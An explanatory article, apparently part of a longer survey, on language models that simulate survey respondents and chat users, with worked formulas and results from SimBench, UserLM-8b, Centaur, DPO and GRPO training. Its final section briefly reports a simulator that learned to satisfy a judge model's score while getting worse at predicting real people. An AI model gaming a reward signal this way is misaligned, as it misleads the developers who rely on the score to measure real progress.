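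A simulated consumer with a given age, income and so on sees the product concept and writes a short reply, such as "I'd probably buy it". A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the rest to sum to one:

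p(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σ (s(k) − s_min), summed over k = 1 to 5

Suppose the similarities to statements 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.44. The reply counts as 0% a "1", 8% a "2", 24% a "3", 40% a "4" and 28% a "5". Without the subtraction, the shares would range only from 15% to 25%, because sentences like "very likely" and "very unlikely" have similar embeddings. Maier and colleagues averaged the result over six sets of reference statements.

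With GPT-4o as the consumer, the three methods they compared did as follows:

| How the rating was obtained | Similarity of distributions | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Model writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Model writes a reply, software compares it with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

The similarity is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so a perfect match scores 1. When asked for a number, the model mostly gave a 3, while most real consumers gave a 4 or 5.

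The last figure in the table is the source of the claim that the method reaches 90% of human reliability. It is about the ranking of products. The team split each survey's participants at random into two halves, and correlated the 57 average ratings from one half with those from the other. This shows how well one group of real people predicts another. They then correlated the simulated averages with those of one human half, and divided:

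correlation attainment = (average correlation of simulation with people) ÷ (average correlation of people with people)

If the two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.8, for example, a simulation that correlated with people at 0.72 would score 90%. The paper calls the correlation between the halves test–retest reliability, although each person answered only once. A score of 90% does not mean that 90% of the simulated answers were right. Correlation also doesn't measure the level or spread of the ratings, and the simulated averages varied much more between products than the real ones did.

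Another experiment shows why both columns of the table are needed. Without a demographic description, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave nearly every product high ratings, as people do. Its distributions were closer to people's than with the description (0.91 against 0.80), but its correlation attainment was at best 50%, compared with 92%, so its ratings lost much of the information about which products people preferred.

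The method needed no training on survey answers, but the researchers had tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. They wrote new statements for a different question, about how relevant the product was. On that question the method reached 82%, compared with 91% when the model rated its own reply, although the method's distributions were still closer to people's. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) also found direct rating by a model more accurate, but notes that such a rating is not an independent measurement. It advises users of the embedding method to focus on writing good reference statements, which matter more than tuning the algorithm.

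Free-text answers make the most sense for ordered scales, and when a company also wants to read the reasons for a rating. The human data in the Colgate-Palmolive study were stated intentions about hypothetical products, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well the method predicts real purchases.

### Measuring the distance

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* points out that total variation distance can be read as the fraction of predicted answers that must change for the prediction to match the real result. In the formula below, TVD(P,Q) is the distance between the distribution of people's answers, P, and the distribution of the model's answers, Q.

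A distance of 0.20 is hard to judge on its own, because some questions are easier to guess than others. SimBench, a benchmark that Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built from 20 existing data sets, therefore compares the model with an even guess U, which gives every option the same share:

S = 100 (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the even guess scores 0. Here is an invented question with three options:

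| | First option | Second option | Third option | Distance from people | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 | 25 |
| Even guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.267 | 0 |
| Everyone picks the first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | −50 |

The model ranks the three options correctly, but it overstates the size of the majority and so scores only 25. A simulator that always gives the most common answer scores worse than a guess made without any information.

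The formula is unreliable when people are almost evenly divided, because the divisor approaches zero. If people split 34/33/33 and the model predicts 40/30/30, the model is off by only 0.06, but S is −800. SimBench avoids this by dividing by the even guess's average distance over the whole data set. If that average is, say, 0.33, the near-even question scores 82 and the question in the table scores 39. A score of zero then means that the model did as well as the even guess over the whole data set, not necessarily on each question.

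A score below 50 doesn't show that a model's predictions are closer to an even split than to people's answers, because the score doesn't measure the model's distance from an even split. In the table above, the model scores 25, but it is 0.20 from people's answers and 0.47 from an even split. The score therefore doesn't support Hu and colleagues' statement that their best model's predictions remain closer to an even split than to people's answers.

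Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options, so predicting "strongly agree" for people who said "agree" is penalized as much as predicting "strongly disagree". Wasserstein distance takes order into account by measuring how far along the scale the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the sampled answers of base models were often close but not exact, so they beat an even guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 on total variation distance.

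Measuring the distribution of answers to one question at a time cannot show whether each simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) describes a Qwen model that came relatively close to people's distributions in one data set but often contradicted itself in another.

### What SimBench found

Hu and colleagues released SimBench in October 2025 with results for 45 models. Its questions cover opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests, factual quizzes and ratings of jokes, and its participants come from more than 130 countries. The team read base models' answers from the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, and asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages. Stating percentages had worked better than letter probabilities for every tuned model on which the team compared the two methods.

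Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Thirty-four of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which is worse than guessing evenly across the possible answers.

Larger models generally did better. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. The gains follow the logarithm of model size, so each further gain requires multiplying the size again. However, Gemma 3 did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

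Longer reasoning had almost no effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, slightly less than without one, and o4-mini gained about one point from a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step deliberation is too rational to match the quick judgements people make. They didn't test this explanation, though it fits the finding that the Columbia twins were too rational.

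The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and jokes, even the best models often scored worse than a guess that gave every answer the same probability. The models also did worse when the prompt named a specific group. The drop averaged 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, about 5 points for political or ideological groups and for religious affiliation, and only 1.2 points for gender. The team had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop on a typical question is probably smaller.

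### Why instruction tuning both helps and hurts

SimBench compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where people largely agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 75/25 split on a two-option question. On the most divided questions, the tuned versions scored lower than the base models.

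Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that 60% of people in the training text answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. Next-token training scores the model by the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, so the model scores best by giving yes a probability of 0.6 and no a probability of 0.4. If it ruled out "no", its score would drop sharply every time someone gave that answer.

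Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs. If the scorer likes "yes" even slightly more, the model earns most by always answering yes. Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With a reward of 1 for yes, 0 for no and β = 0.5, the 60/40 split becomes 92/8. Such sharpening does little harm on a question where 95% of people agree, but on a divided question it removes most of the minority answers.

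Tuning also makes the model better at following instructions, including the instruction to predict a particular group's answers. Hu and colleagues break the effect down statistically, attributing a gain of 6.46 to tuning itself, most likely through better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 to narrower output. Among models above roughly 10 billion parameters, the tuned version usually scores higher overall.

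The tuned models stated percentages while the base models didn't, so some of the difference between them may come from the method of asking. The argument about rewards also applies most directly to sampled answers, where Grief-Albert and colleagues found the much larger loss.

### Where 2026 models stand

The SimBench results stop at models from spring 2025, so 40.80 doesn't measure what current models can do. The nearest comparison comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who asked Claude Opus 4.6 for percentages on their 59 economic questions. Its average distance from people's answers was 0.142, against 0.271 for an even guess, or 48% less error. On the SimBench averages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 45% less error than an even guess (0.191 against 0.348). The questions differ, so this is weak evidence about progress, but it doesn't suggest a large improvement. Claude Opus 5.5's distances on European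 surveys were much smaller, but its task was easier because it received a reference distribution and had to predict how a group departed from it.

Simulated answers still varied too little in late 2026. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated social science experiments and compared the standardised effects with the published ones. A standardised effect is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers, so a simulation with half the real spread doubles the effect even if the difference between the groups is correct. The average error for frontier models was between 1.25 and 3.90, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. For Chiron, a model the team had trained on human answers and published experimental results, the average error was 0.22.

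## Training a simulator on what users wrote

A model trained as an assistant still writes polite, complete and cooperative messages when told to play a user. Developers can also train the model on what real users wrote, mainly to correct this fault, which prompting doesn't remove.

In Kang's example from a travel-planning task, the user has a private list of ten wishes, such as outdoor seating, and the assistant opens by asking how they are. The real person said they were fine and thanked the assistant, and a base model wrote much the same. An instruction-tuned model said it was fine and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across several model families, instruction-tuned simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Another model counted the wishes, and part of the gap arises because instruction-tuned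 models repeat the list's wording, which is easier for the counting model to detect.

Newer assistants playing users still reveal more of their request in the first message than real users do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that real users gave 56% of their request in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 70% to 77%. An AI agent tested on these simulated users therefore has an easier job than it will have with customers.

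### The assistant inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two lists is a direction in that space. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction from the assistant's role to the user's.

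They had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, reflect on each of 720 real chats twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The "user role vector" is the average difference in activations:

v = average over chats of [h(user's view) − h(assistant's view)]

Both reflections concern the same chat, so its topic largely cancels out. The team then added a multiple of v to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. When given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture but not told to act as a user, the unsteered model wrote one long sentence about manuals, parts and tools, while the steered model wrote two short ones asking for help. Steering raised the average score for brevity, informality and holding back detail from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale of 1 to 5, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed weakly away from most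 of the directions the team had extracted for assistant-like traits, such as "accommodating" and "cooperative".

The steering results are good evidence that the assistant's manner corresponds to something measurable in the model, because changing that part of the model changes the behaviour. They don't show which stage of training produced it.

Steering is also hard to calibrate. In 735 chats that the real user had left after the eighth turn, the model predicted the user would leave in 67% with steering, up from 48% without it. But the model picked the right turn at most 5.9% of the time, and strong steering often made it quit at once. When the model played a struggling maths student, strong steering made 57% of its messages express doubt, compared with 34% of real students' messages. Strong steering also weakened the traits of the student described in the prompt. Most of these tests used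 one model and relied on other models as judges.

### How UserLM-8b learned the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b to write the user's half of a chat. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. WildChat had 478,498 conversations in English, but many were near-copies, including as many as 81,196 from one template. Removing the near-copies left 384,336. The team never divided one user's conversations between the training and test data, so the test measured how well the model predicts people it had not trained on.

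GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted in each conversation. In one example that the team wrote to guide it, a person had typed "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria", and the summary was that the user wanted recommendations of places to see in Algeria. This summary, called the intent, is deliberately vague. The simulator can't be directed to a particular task without an intent, but it just repeats the intent if every detail is included.

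A chat with K user messages yields K + 1 training examples. In the first, the model receives only the intent and has to produce the opening message. In the following ones it receives the intent and the conversation so far, and has to produce the user's next message. In the last, it has to produce a special token that ends the conversation, since real users usually leave without comment. The Algeria chat has one user message, so it yields two examples. Training minimises

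−Σ log P(uₜ | intent, conversation before uₜ)

where uₜ is what the user typed at turn t, or the end token. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the user's actual words. The training set had about 1.05 million such examples.

Naous and colleagues trained their simulator from Llama3-8b-Base, and also tried starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. After identical training, the instruction-tuned version kept slightly better to its role and its request. But Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave the instruction-tuned version's messages an average 57% probability of being human-written, compared with 80% for the base version's.

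WildChat limited what UserLM-8b could learn. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the dataset's conversations were with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024. People may write differently to the much stronger assistants of late 2026. The model also imitates a general chatbot user, with no persona beyond the intent.

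### Perplexity

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

Here the xᵢ are the N tokens that real users typed. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

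Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on WildChat users held out from training and on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 chats. Each model received the intent:

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-Base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

The smaller UserLM-1b beat both untrained 8-billion-parameter models by a wide margin, so the training mattered more than the size.

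The untrained base model did worse than the assistant, which seems to contradict Kang. In Kang's figures for chats from a similar collection, a base model from Mistral had a perplexity of 3.3 and its instruction-tuned version 4.3. Kang's test was easier because, on those chats, it scored only the last user message, when the earlier conversation offers plenty of clues. The UserLM-8b test included opening messages, which a model must predict from the intent alone. The layout of the prompt may also matter, since a base model has no training in following instructions.

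Fine-tuning has a similar effect on larger models. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 15.26 for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B told to play a user, and 3.30 for its base version after training on WildChat. The 3.30 can't be compared directly with UserLM-8b's 4.33, because the two models split text into tokens differently and were tested on different data.

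Perplexity also doesn't measure how early mistakes build up over a simulated conversation, because during the test the model predicts each message from the real conversation so far.

### Does it behave like a user?

The UserLM-8b team therefore also tested behaviour, comparing the model with GPT-4o, which had instructions to spread out its request, keep messages short and make occasional typos:

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
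|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the intent (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |
| Average probability of being human, by Pangram | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0 | 94.7 | |

F1 combines the share of real conversation endings that the model identified with the share of its own endings that were correct, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation.

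In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 60% of the time. In the last test, the assistant can't say who sang a song and suggests exploring unusual musical instruments instead. UserLM-8b usually repeated its question, while GPT-4o more often went along with the suggestion. Neither test has a human comparison, and some real users would guess the answer or follow the suggestion, so a simulator that scores near 100 isn't necessarily realistic.

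The second row is meant to show whether a simulator reveals its request gradually and in its own words, but a simulator that never makes that request would also share few words with the intent.

Training on user messages appears to improve the wording more than the decisions. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tested whether simulators complain at the same points as real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a prompt had an F1 of 79.0 and the fine-tuned Gemma3-27B had 73.8, though this comparison may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro because it also labelled the complaints. On a measure of how closely the text resembles human writing, where 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.86 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64.

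### Is a harder user a more realistic one?

UserLM-8b became known mainly for lowering an assistant's score. GPT-4o acted as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, with ten conversations for each. It solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous, Laban and colleagues conclude that the more realistic simulation better estimates how well assistants do with people.

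A lower score can't establish that by itself, because a simulator typing nonsense would lower it further. No real people did these tasks with the assistant, so there is no human success rate to say which figure is closer. The results for the two kinds of task also point to another explanation:

| | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Facts revealed, GPT-4o as user | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Facts revealed, UserLM-8b | 76.5% | 76.6% |
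| Assistant's success, GPT-4o as user | 85% | 70% |
| Assistant's success, UserLM-8b | 46% | 63% |

UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of the facts needed to solve the maths problems, and no assistant can reliably solve a problem with a number missing. Judging from the averages, maths made up less than a third of the tasks but caused roughly 70% of the fall. Some real users also forget to mention things, but the study didn't measure how many.

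In this experiment, the team also prevented UserLM-8b from ending the conversation and discarded any message over 25 words, because long messages tended to give away the whole problem. The word limit forced UserLM-8b to spread its request over several messages, so this behaviour came partly from the software as well as the training. In 44% of conversations, UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the task, such as avoiding Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions, which can make a program harder to write.

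Later tests confirmed that UserLM-8b has trouble staying on task, and it ranked low in one that used customer-service tasks. Gul and colleagues counted a simulated conversation as valid if it ended properly, avoided faults such as copying the intent, conveyed at least 80% of the request, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors:

| Who wrote the user's messages | Request conveyed | Passed as human | Valid |
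|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

UserLM-8b produced a valid conversation half the time when the request had one part, but only 3% of the time when it had four. Nearly a third of its messages conveyed no part of the request, compared with 7% of real users' messages. Two of the detectors were trained with WildChat as their source of human messages, which favours simulators trained on the same collection.

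Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0-SFT from an instruction-tuned Llama model using only supervised fine-tuning. It still passed as human more often than UserLM-8b, so starting from a base model may matter less than the earlier comparison suggested. But the training data also changed, with more recent chats and none that had only one user message. Further training with rewards raised the share of valid conversations to 46.2%.

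### Training on survey answers

For simulated respondents, the natural training material is the answers people gave in earlier surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built SubPOP, a data set that pairs questions with the response distributions of groups such as Americans living in the South. They trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center by minimising

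Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], summed over the answers a

where p(a) is the share of the group that gave answer a and q(a) is the probability the model gives it. As in next-token training, the loss is lowest when the model's shares match the group's. A model trained only on each group's most common answer would learn to ignore the minority.

The test used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For Llama-3-70B, the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.160 with the best prompt to 0.096 after training. Guessing that answers were spread evenly across the options scored 0.208. Two samples of real respondents differed by 0.033, so training removed about half of the error above that level. Llama-2-7B, a tenth the size, reached 0.121 after training, which was better than Llama-3-70B with the best prompt.

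Both surveys are American, so the test provides little evidence about other countries. A strong general model may also not need such training. The model trained to simulate European populations did worse on entirely new questions than Claude Opus 5.5 did with a few examples in its prompt.

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trains models on individual answers instead of group shares. Its data set, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that were not in the training data, a fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than the original model's and 13% better than GPT-4o's. When the training data included some conditions of a study, predictions for its other conditions improved by 71%. Such a model is therefore most useful for adding variations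 to an experiment that researchers have already run with people.

### Centaur and the shortcut objection

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich trained a model called Centaur on transcripts of psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than ten million decisions, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*. For each trial, Centaur reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice. *Centaur: A model without a theory* criticises the model but accepts that it predicted these choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that Centaur explained just under 10% of the variation in people's behaviour on some tasks and over 90% on others.

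Centaur also predicted new participants and some new tasks well, but critics suspect that it relies on a shortcut. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can often guess the next one from the previous ones without understanding the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four, and did so again when the instructions told it always to answer "J", although a model that followed them would have predicted people badly. Given only the list of past choices, it still won on two tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to these sequences, and finds that it did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks once the choice history was removed.

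The same experiments also partly support Centaur. It did significantly better on every task with the real instructions than without them, so it evidently uses them, even if it doesn't need them to win. Binz had made a different case to The New York Times (2025) before these criticisms appeared. People who watch games similar to rock, paper, scissors can learn to predict human players but struggle when an equation generates the moves, and Centaur showed the same pattern. Binz took this as a sign that the model had learned something important about human cognition, but a model that had only learned the regularities in human play could probably show the same pattern.

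Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how the mind works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, described in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, found its short-term memory and reaction times unlike people's. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict choices. The shortcut is a bigger problem for simulation, because Centaur's best-known scores come from predicting a real person's next choice from their earlier ones. A simulated participant starts with no such history, so the model has to base every later choice on choices it generated itself.

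## Preference optimisation for simulators

Supervised fine-tuning trains a simulator only on what real users did, so the model never learns which of its own outputs are mistakes. Preference optimisation adds this information by comparing two outputs and making the better one more probable.

The word "preference" has two meanings in this work. One is a person's taste, which the simulator has to predict, such as a film-site visitor's preference for thrillers over musicals. The other, used in "preference optimisation", is a ranking of two outputs. When developers train an assistant, people usually rank the outputs by helpfulness. For a simulator, the better output is the one closer to what the real person did, even if the person was rude, vague or mistaken. If someone who prefers thrillers clicked on a musical, the output that picks the musical ranks higher.

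### How direct preference optimisation works

Reinforcement learning from human rankings normally needs a separate reward model to score the outputs. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, of strength β, leads to the formula given earlier for sharpened survey answers: new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns that formula around, as Liu, Fang and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025):

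reward = β log (new probability ÷ old probability) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when developers compare two outputs for the same prompt. They can therefore use the change in the main model's own probabilities instead of a reward model.

DPO also needs an assumption about how rewards relate to rankings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which output A beats output B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, and equal rewards give 50%. For each pair, training then minimises

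loss = −log σ(β(a − r))

a = log π(accepted | x) − log π_ref(accepted | x)

r = log π(rejected | x) − log π_ref(rejected | x)

Here x is the prompt, which describes the person and the situation. The accepted output is the one that ranked higher, and the rejected output is the other. π is an output's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. So a measures how far training has raised the probability of the accepted output, and r measures the same for the rejected one.

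Before training, the two models are identical, so a and r are both 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the accepted output by 2 and lowers that of the rejected output by 3. The accepted output becomes about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The difference a − r is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to −log 0.622, or 0.474.

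With β at 0.5, the same change would reduce the loss to 0.079, and moving further would lower it only slightly. A high β therefore keeps the model close to the reference.

The loss depends only on the gap between a and r. If the log-probability of the accepted output fell by 1 and that of the rejected output fell by 6, the loss would also be 0.474, even though the model would give a lower probability to what the real user did. A falling loss therefore does not by itself show that a simulator is getting better at predicting people.

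### Choosing from a list: UserMirrorer

Recommendation services record enormous numbers of real choices, which can supply the rankings. *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes UserMirrorer, which turns such records into DPO pairs. The data come from eight domains: news, films, short videos, books, mobile apps, games, music and shopping.

Each case gives the simulator a memory and a list of items. The memory is plain text about the user, such as an age range, an occupation and the films they rated. The items are labelled with letters, and the simulator has to pick one item.

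Only the news data included the full list each user saw. For the other seven domains, the team built the lists by mixing random items, items a recommendation algorithm would suggest to that user, and items similar to the one the user chose. They then inserted the real choice at a random position.

The records contain clicks but not the reasons for them, so Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each invented ten "decision processes" per scene. Nobody checked these with the users. Following a model from consumer research, each process covers what prompted the user, which features of the items matter, and how the user weighs them, whether intuitively, logically or somewhere in between.

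Wei and colleagues then looked for scenes that the small model found hard. The small model read each decision process and gave a probability to every item on the list. The uncertainty in its predictions splits into two parts:

H(choice) = I(choice; process) + average H(choice | process)

H is entropy, as it is for survey answers, but here it is not rescaled to a maximum of 1. The term I measures how much the prediction depends on which process the model read, and the team treats this as ambiguity in the scene. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the model has read a process, which the team attributes to the model's limited ability.

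The selection favours scenes where the small model is much more uncertain given its own reasoning than given the large model's. Suppose a list has five items. Given its own reasoning, the small model assigns them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, an entropy of 1.42. Given the large model's reasoning, it assigns 90% to one item and 2.5% to each of the others, an entropy of 0.46. The large model's reasoning evidently contains something the small model's lacks, so the scene is a good candidate for training.

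A confident prediction can still be wrong, so the team compared each predicted choice with the real one. It accepted the processes that led to the item the user chose and rejected the others. It then paired the most confident accepted process with the most confident rejected one. If no process led to the real choice, the team discarded the scene as probable noise, such as an accidental click. This rule also removes deliberate but surprising choices, so it probably makes the simulated users more predictable than real ones.

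The final training set had 10,000 scenes. The small model first went through SFT on the accepted processes and then through DPO on the pairs. In the test, every list had five items, so guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Model | Constructed lists, seven domains | Real lists, news |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.7% | 19.9% |
| The same model after SFT | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| The same model after SFT and DPO | 55.0% | 34.0% |
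| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 39.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.6% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 47.7% | 34.8% |

On the constructed lists, a model with 3 billion parameters beat the best proprietary model tested, a preview from November 2025. Its accuracy ranged from 34.7% for mobile apps to 86.9% for books.

On the real lists, the trained model was right only 34.0% of the time, no better than Gemini. News clicks may be harder to predict, but the constructed lists also include random items that are easy to rule out. Because the team built the training and test lists by the same method, the model may also have learned to recognise which item the team had inserted. The 34.0% is therefore a better guide to how such a simulator would do on a live service.

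Most of the improvement came from training on real choices. With randomly selected scenes and no decision processes, the small model reached 48.3% on the constructed lists. Adding decision processes raised this to 53.9%, and then selecting scenes by uncertainty raised it to 55.0%. On the real lists, the corresponding figures were 25.7%, 31.4% and 34.0%. The made-up reasons in the decision processes evidently help the model predict choices, but this doesn't show that users chose for those reasons.

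Wei and colleagues also added simulated choices to the training data of several recommendation algorithms. For one algorithm on the games data, the share of held-out choices that appeared among its top five suggestions rose from 5.19% to 5.64% with the trained simulator and fell to 4.62% with the untrained one. For another algorithm, on the film data, the two simulators helped about equally.

The simulator's biggest omission is users who choose nothing. Its probabilities over the listed items sum to one, so it has to pick something from every list, however bad. Real users often scroll past everything or leave. A service that tested its recommendations on these simulated users would learn which of five films appeals most, but not whether anyone would watch any of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to a lack of public data about users who leave. Their simulator also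 reads only text, although pictures and sound influence which videos and songs people choose.

### Scoring written replies

A program can check whether a simulator picked the right item, but a written reply has no such simple test. Researchers have to decide what to reward, and several recent simulators use the same reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several replies, and a scorer gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

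advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four replies receive rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67, so training makes the last reply more probable and the other three less probable. A limit on each update, typically around 20%, stops one reply that scored well by chance from changing the model too much.

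DPO can train on a fixed set of preference pairs, while GRPO needs a way to score new outputs throughout training. In UserMirrorer, GRPO with a simple reward reached 52.7% on the constructed lists, slightly below DPO.

**Similarity to the real reply.** One way to score a simulated reply is to have another language model judge how closely it matches the real one. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that imitating the exact words is a mistake, because the same person might express the same disagreement through sarcasm one day and plain criticism the next. In the paper's tests, models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learned users' tone but often gave the opposite opinion to the user's.

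A single similarity score also doesn't show the model which part of a reply was right. If a real comment on a disaster expresses sympathy for the victims and opposition to a policy, a simulated reply with only the sympathy may score the same as one with only the opposition. Wu and colleagues therefore also have the model describe the user's state along one of six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and style of communication. The judge scores several such descriptions side by side against the real reply. At test time, the model reasons about these states before it writes.

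Across six data sets of comments, reviews, emails and chats, the untrained Qwen3-8B had an average similarity score of 9.5 out of 100, which fell to 6.5 after SFT. GRPO with a single similarity score reached 10.4. HumanLM scored highest, at 13.2, but by this measure it still misses most of what people say.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their own reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4% of them, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. The paper gives two figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share who found HumanLM's reply largely similar to their own, but only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of people out of 111.

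**Probability of the real reply.** Another option does without a judge. The model writes down some reasoning z about the conversation x, and the reward is the log-probability it then gives to what the person really said, y:

reward = log π(y | x, z)

Reasoning that makes the real reply less surprising earns more. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared this reward with a judge's score for similarity and completeness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on written everyday conversations and asked two people to choose between simulated and real replies in 100 of them:

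| Training | Log-probability of the real reply | How often people chose the simulated reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, but the model got worse at predicting people. Reasoning made the problem worse because it helped the model satisfy the judge. With the log-probability reward, reasoning appeared to help, although 100 conversations are too few to tell whether the difference between 49.75% and 47.25% is real.

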